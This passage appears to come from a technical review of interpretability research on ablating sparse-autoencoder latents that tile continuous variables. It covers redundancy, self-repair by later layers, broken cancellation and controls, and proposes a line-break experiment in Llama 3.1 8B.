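The mass latents matter as a group. But Neeraj and Sarkar measured the effect of removing one latent in logits and the effect of removing a group in accuracy, so we can't tell how quickly the damage grew as the group got larger. They also chose latents by rank correlation with mass, which measures how consistently a latent's activation rises or falls as mass increases. The activation of a tile in the middle of the range rises and then falls, so its correlation with mass could be close to zero. If the SAEs contained tiles, the groups may have left out many of them.

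When Neeraj and Sarkar repeated the experiment with newly trained SAEs, removing the mass group lowered accuracy every time, by 3.9 to 9.1 points. Yet in groups that replicated, at most 15% of the latents had a close match in the corresponding group from another SAE. The researchers suggest that each SAE may tile the same subspace differently, so that no single latent is essential to the description. Bhalla and colleagues found something similar in Llama, where the shape of a manifold was more consistent across SAEs than the latents that covered it.

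Latents that each respond to one name divide up the possible names much as tiles do, although names aren't a continuous variable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports an experiment on such latents in GPT-2, in which the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing one latent lowered the correct name's lead over the other by 0.67 logits on average when the correct name was the one that latent responds to, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. Removing fifteen latents at once still left the model correct on 98% of prompts.

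This result has a simpler explanation than strong redundancy. If the fifteen latents respond to different names, each prompt probably loses only one latent that matters to it, however many the researcher removes. A loss of 0.67 logits then changes the answer only where the lead was smaller than that. The equivalent for a continuous variable would be removing fifteen scattered tiles and counting the wrong answers, which would reveal little about the effect of removing a run of neighbouring tiles.

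Another ablation of a group of neurons had no visible effect. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* describes a network that learned to recognise how many items were in an image. Some of its neurons responded most strongly to a particular number before this training and to the same number afterwards. When the researchers cut the connections from these neurons to the output layer, accuracy still reached 99.7%. When they kept only these neurons, accuracy fell to 25%.

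The cut connections led directly to the output, so no later layer could have compensated for their loss. Either the other neurons already carried enough information about the number, or the trained output layer gave these neurons little weight. The 25% result fits the second explanation but isn't conclusive, because an output layer that learned to use all the neurons may work badly with any small subset of them.

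### Removing the latents for one angle

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) removed one part of a known variable's range in a transformer trained on recordings from mouse brains. One of the model's tasks was to identify, from the activity of neurons in the visual cortex, which of eight directions, 45° apart, a striped pattern had moved in. The original model was right about 45% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and inserting an SAE with 192 latents lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points.

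They then zeroed clusters of latents tuned to 0° and repeated this in twelve separately trained SAEs. Decoding of 0° became much worse, while decoding of the other seven directions changed little. We would expect this if the latents divide the circle into fairly separate stretches. In the broad code of the worked example, removing the units near 0° would also have distorted decoding of the neighbouring directions.

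The experiment doesn't show what one latent contributes, because a cluster can contain many latents with similar tuning (the 270° cluster had 14). The way Freeman and colleagues selected latents also made a specific effect more likely. They determined each latent's preferred direction from the model's predictions, so they removed latents that tended to be active when the model predicted 0°.

The results are easier to interpret, though, because Freeman and colleagues placed the SAE just before the final linear layer, where nothing after it could compensate for the removed latents. Any decoding that survived must have come from the remaining latents or from the constant terms in the readout.

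### Networks in which one unit matters

Single latents had visible effects in a model of three-dimensional shapes. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied Dora-VAE, which compresses a shape into up to 4,096 vectors, each tied to a point on the shape, and then rebuilds the shape from them. They trained an SAE with 512 latents on these vectors. Most of the latents responded to points in one or more stripes along an axis, so they tiled position.

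Latent 313 was active mainly at one end of the vertical (z) axis. When Miao and colleagues removed it, parts of the shape disappeared and others appeared elsewhere. They also replaced latent 363 with latent 426, which responds to a different region of the y axis, and kept the activation the same. The affected parts moved to the new region and kept their local form.

This is a counterexample to the idea that removing one tile rarely matters, and three things may explain it. Only about eight latents are active for each vector, and they have to represent all three coordinates and anything else about the point, which leaves little room for overlap along any one axis. Miao and colleagues also removed the latent from every vector where it was active, so a whole region of the shape lost it at once. Finally, the output is a shape, so a displacement is visible even when it would be too small to change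 a language model's choice between two words.

Some of the latents respond to several separate stripes, as Llama's latents for the last digit of a year do. Removing one of these could leave the model unable to tell distant positions apart, which would do more damage than a small shift.

Miao and colleagues also made 848,000 ablations across 53,000 objects, removing each latent in steps of 5%. The error usually followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. For the latents with the largest effects, the steep part tended to be near the halfway point.

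An S-shaped response could hide redundancy even if no later layer adjusts. If three identical latents contribute equally, removing one takes away a third of their joint contribution, which may fall on the flat part of the curve. Removing a second passes the halfway point and could do far more than twice the damage of removing one. Testing each latent separately would show three small effects.

*Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* compares disrupting single units with disrupting a whole population. The researchers trained an agent to navigate, then added noise to units that resembled place cells, either one at a time or all together. In a task that depended on a map-like sense of position, both kinds of disruption harmed performance more than disrupting other types of unit did. The researchers conclude that each individual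 place cell is important.

However, adding noise to a unit isn't the same as deleting it. A noisy place cell can send a false signal by indicating its location when the agent is somewhere else, whereas a deleted one sends no signal. The result is therefore weaker evidence about deletion than it first appears. Harm from one noisy unit also wouldn't show whether its neighbours could have compensated if it had been deleted.

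### What a random set should match

The best-controlled group ablations in language models don't involve continuous variables, but their method would work for tiles. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied how Gemma 2 2B follows patterns in its prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of arbitrary words, and the model has to give the right label when a set appears again. They found the latents active on at least 90% of a task's prompts, then zeroed them all at the last token.

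Each experiment compared the chosen latents with 20 random sets of the same size, whose latents were active about as often and as strongly. In the label task, removing nine chosen latents from one SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing a random set lowered it to 93.6% on average. Accuracy started at 100% because Hoang and colleagues used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. Removing the chosen latents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in the weakest case the accuracies were close, at 95.7% and 98.3%.

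Random removal alone caused an average drop of up to 8 points. Hoang and colleagues point out that their results don't show that every latent in a set is necessary. Their selection rule would also exclude almost any tile, because a tile is inactive over most of its variable's range.

Matching groups of features on how often and how strongly they activate may not be enough for a fair comparison. Neeraj and Sarkar also compared the total size of the vectors that each group contributed. Ablating one of their groups lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, more than ablating any of its matched random groups, but its contribution was about twice as large as theirs. Neeraj and Sarkar didn't count this result as evidence, since a larger change would be expected to do more damage whatever it represented.

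Some researchers avoid the problem of redundancy by steering, which means adding a latent's direction instead of removing it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour already known to be tied to it, so the researchers used steering instead. Steering works even when other latents carry the same signal, but it shows only that the network responds to more of that signal, not that it relies on the latent on ordinary inputs.

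### Latents that fire at another token

An ablation can miss a latent's effect if the researcher looks for the latent at the wrong token, because language models can store a quantity at one token and use it many tokens later. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how often this matters. They selected latents whose activations varied with the model's answers, calculated the effect of zeroing each one at every token except the first, and compared this with the prediction of a probe that read only the last token.

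In GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models, between 29% and 37% of the selected cases had a noticeable effect even though the probe predicted almost none. Almost all of these latents were never active at the last token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of such cases was 4%, but that figure is based on only 23 cases.

The calculation used gradients, which estimate how much a small change to an activation would affect the output. Guo and colleagues checked it by carrying out the ablations. When an ablation had an effect, the gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. Gradients could therefore help a researcher choose which tiles to ablate, but they can't replace ablation because they are less reliable for large changes.

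The effect of ablating a tile can depend on the token position where it is ablated. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the line width at the newline tokens, but computes whether to break the line many tokens later. Zeroing a line-width feature only at the last token would change nothing, because the feature would be inactive there, but zeroing it at the newline tokens could change where the model breaks the line.

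### Damage from broken cancellation

Conversely, removing a latent can do a lot of damage unrelated to the property it appears to represent. This happens when several latents have unwanted components that normally cancel out.

Suppose a network's activation is (2, 0), and an SAE reconstructs it as (1, 1) + (1, −1). Removing the second latent leaves (1, 1). This halves the first coordinate, as intended, but also changes the second from 0 to 1. That change may disrupt later layers even if the lost half of the first coordinate was unimportant.

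Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few activations in language models are so large that one direction can account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. The sparse autoencoders they trained often rebuilt this direction from many latents that each pointed only partly along it. The paper also calls these latents "tiles", but they share a single direction and don't cover a continuous variable. These latents made up about 1% of the active dictionary but accounted for up to 66 times that share of the total ablation effect.

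To find the cause, Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each of the 50 most important latents into the part along the main direction and the part perpendicular to it. In four models, removing only the perpendicular part reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent. This is strong evidence that most of the damage came from breaking the cancellation.

The most important latents were also the least reproducible. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 matched across SAEs in the affected models. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token lowers the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, so tests of tiles in that model should exclude it.

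Tiles for a continuous variable also rely on cancellation, but this cancellation affects the variable itself. In the circle of ten, the sideways parts of the arrows cancel, so removing one arrow shifts the decoded angle. A researcher could separate the two kinds of damage by splitting the tile's contribution into parts inside and outside the variable's subspace. If removing only the outside part causes most of the damage, the ablation provides little evidence about the variable.

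### Whether later layers compensate

Research on self-repair began with attention heads. When researchers removed the heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name to the end of a sentence, other heads, which they named backup heads, partly took over this function. McGrath and colleagues later found that whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensated for one another, which they called the Hydra effect. According to Ahmad and colleagues, later work attributed self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a small number of neurons.

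Gong and colleagues report how much backups can compensate for removed heads. In GPT-2 small, the logit for the right name was normally 2.57 higher than the logit for the wrong one. Removing the three main heads reduced this difference by only 0.28, while removing them together with their backups reduced it by 1.30.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked how the response developed in Pythia-410M as researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads one after another. The backup heads' net contribution rose. Other heads, which normally suppress the copied token, suppressed it less and less, and their effect had almost vanished by the tenth removal. In this case, much of the apparent repair came from this weakening suppression as there was less to suppress. This fits the constant opposition that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

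Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. In the models where two neurons carried most of the signal, weakening both by a small amount moved the later components more than the sum of the responses to weakening each one alone. They attribute the difference to the signal that the untouched neuron still carried when only one was weakened. The same could happen with tiles, because the neighbours of a missing tile still carry most of the value and later layers may have little to respond to. Downstream compensation might then appear only when a researcher removes several neighbours.

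When a block is ablated, later layers might compensate just as they would for any disturbance of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in a vision model by comparing ablations with artificial changes of the same size and position, unrelated to what the removed block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the change. A similar control would work for ablating one feature in a tiling family.

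None of these experiments removed tiles, and nobody seems to have measured how much later layers compensate for a missing one. Freezing the suspected backup heads at their normal outputs would be a good way to measure this. Suppose a newline normally leads the next word by 3.0 logits, and removing a count tile reduces the lead to 2.6. If freezing the heads as well reduces it to 1.8, they had been restoring 0.8 logits. If it stays at 2.6, they had restored nothing, and neighbouring tiles or another pathway may explain the small effect.

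A second check is to decode the variable immediately after the ablation, using a probe trained on the intact network. No later layer has run yet, so any surviving information is due to passive compensation. If the decoded count is off by ten characters immediately after the ablation but by only two several layers later, something in between has reduced the error. That could be self-repair, or another pathway that would have added the count even without the ablation. Freezing the components in between would help distinguish the two.

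### A test with neighbouring tiles

The missing comparison could be run on open models. Llama 3.1 8B places many line breaks correctly, and published SAEs for it contain latents that respond to narrow ranges of character counts, including one that peaks near 62 characters.

The researcher would first choose inputs on which this tile could affect the answer. They would wrap ordinary text so that many lines end between about 50 and 75 characters, check where the latent is active, and keep the places where the next word only just fits or only just doesn't. Accuracy alone could miss a real shift, so the score would be the newline's logit minus the next word's logit, plotted against the character count.

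Ablation experiments should use the same inputs for every latent. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* withdrew a claim about how a latent's importance varies between dictionaries, because the tests had used different tokens for each dictionary.

The researcher would then zero the latent at every token where it is active, apart from the first, and leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. They would repeat this with the two nearest neighbours, then the three nearest, and so on up to the whole family. The last step should also remove the subspace that represents the count, in case the SAE missed some members of the family.

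Each removal needs to be compared with the removal of random sets of unrelated latents, matched for number, activation frequency and size of contribution, and with the removal of widely spaced tiles from the same family. The circle of ten shows why the second comparison is useful. The table gives the mean squared error of the summed arrow over the whole circle, as a share of the arrow's squared length.

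| Tiles removed | Broad code | Intermediate code | Narrow code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Two neighbours | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| Three neighbours | 24% | 25% | 27% |
| Three far apart | 11% | 17% | 21% |
| All ten | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing three neighbouring tiles does about the same average damage in every code. But compared with removing three distant tiles, it does 2.2 times as much damage in the broad code, 1.5 times as much in the intermediate code and 1.3 times as much in the narrow one. The ratio is therefore a rough measure of how much neighbouring tiles overlap. For this comparison, the score should cover the whole range of counts, because distant tiles affect different inputs. Real networks may give different ratios, since later layers don't have to respond in proportion to the error.

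The choice of replacement value can also change how strongly components appear to interact. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) removed groups of attention heads together and compared the strength of two interactions between groups. The two strengths differed by 0.750 with mean-ablation and by 0.413 with zero-ablation. Zeroing a long run of tiles also produces a pattern that no real count would produce.

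Substitution avoids this problem by giving the whole family the activations it would have at another count, rather than deleting the tiles. Changing only one tile would leave its neighbours indicating the old count. If Llama uses the family, raising the represented count should make the model break lines earlier, and lowering it should make the model break them later. This happened in Haiku when Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count.

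In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained a network to move an agent along a track and stop in a reward zone. The network's neurons didn't tile location but mostly ramped up or down with it, and two components of their joint activity followed the agent's position. When they fixed these components at values for places far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped. When they used values for the zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track.

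In Llama, if substituting another count moves the line breaks but deleting one tile doesn't, the model uses the count and something else makes up for the missing tile. Deleting runs of neighbouring tiles and freezing the heads should then show whether overlap between tiles or self-repair is responsible. If substitution has no effect either, the latents may reflect a count that the model doesn't use at that layer, or the SAE may have missed the part it does use. Repeating the substitution with the average activations for each count, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would help distinguish these two explanations because it doesn't depend on the SAE.
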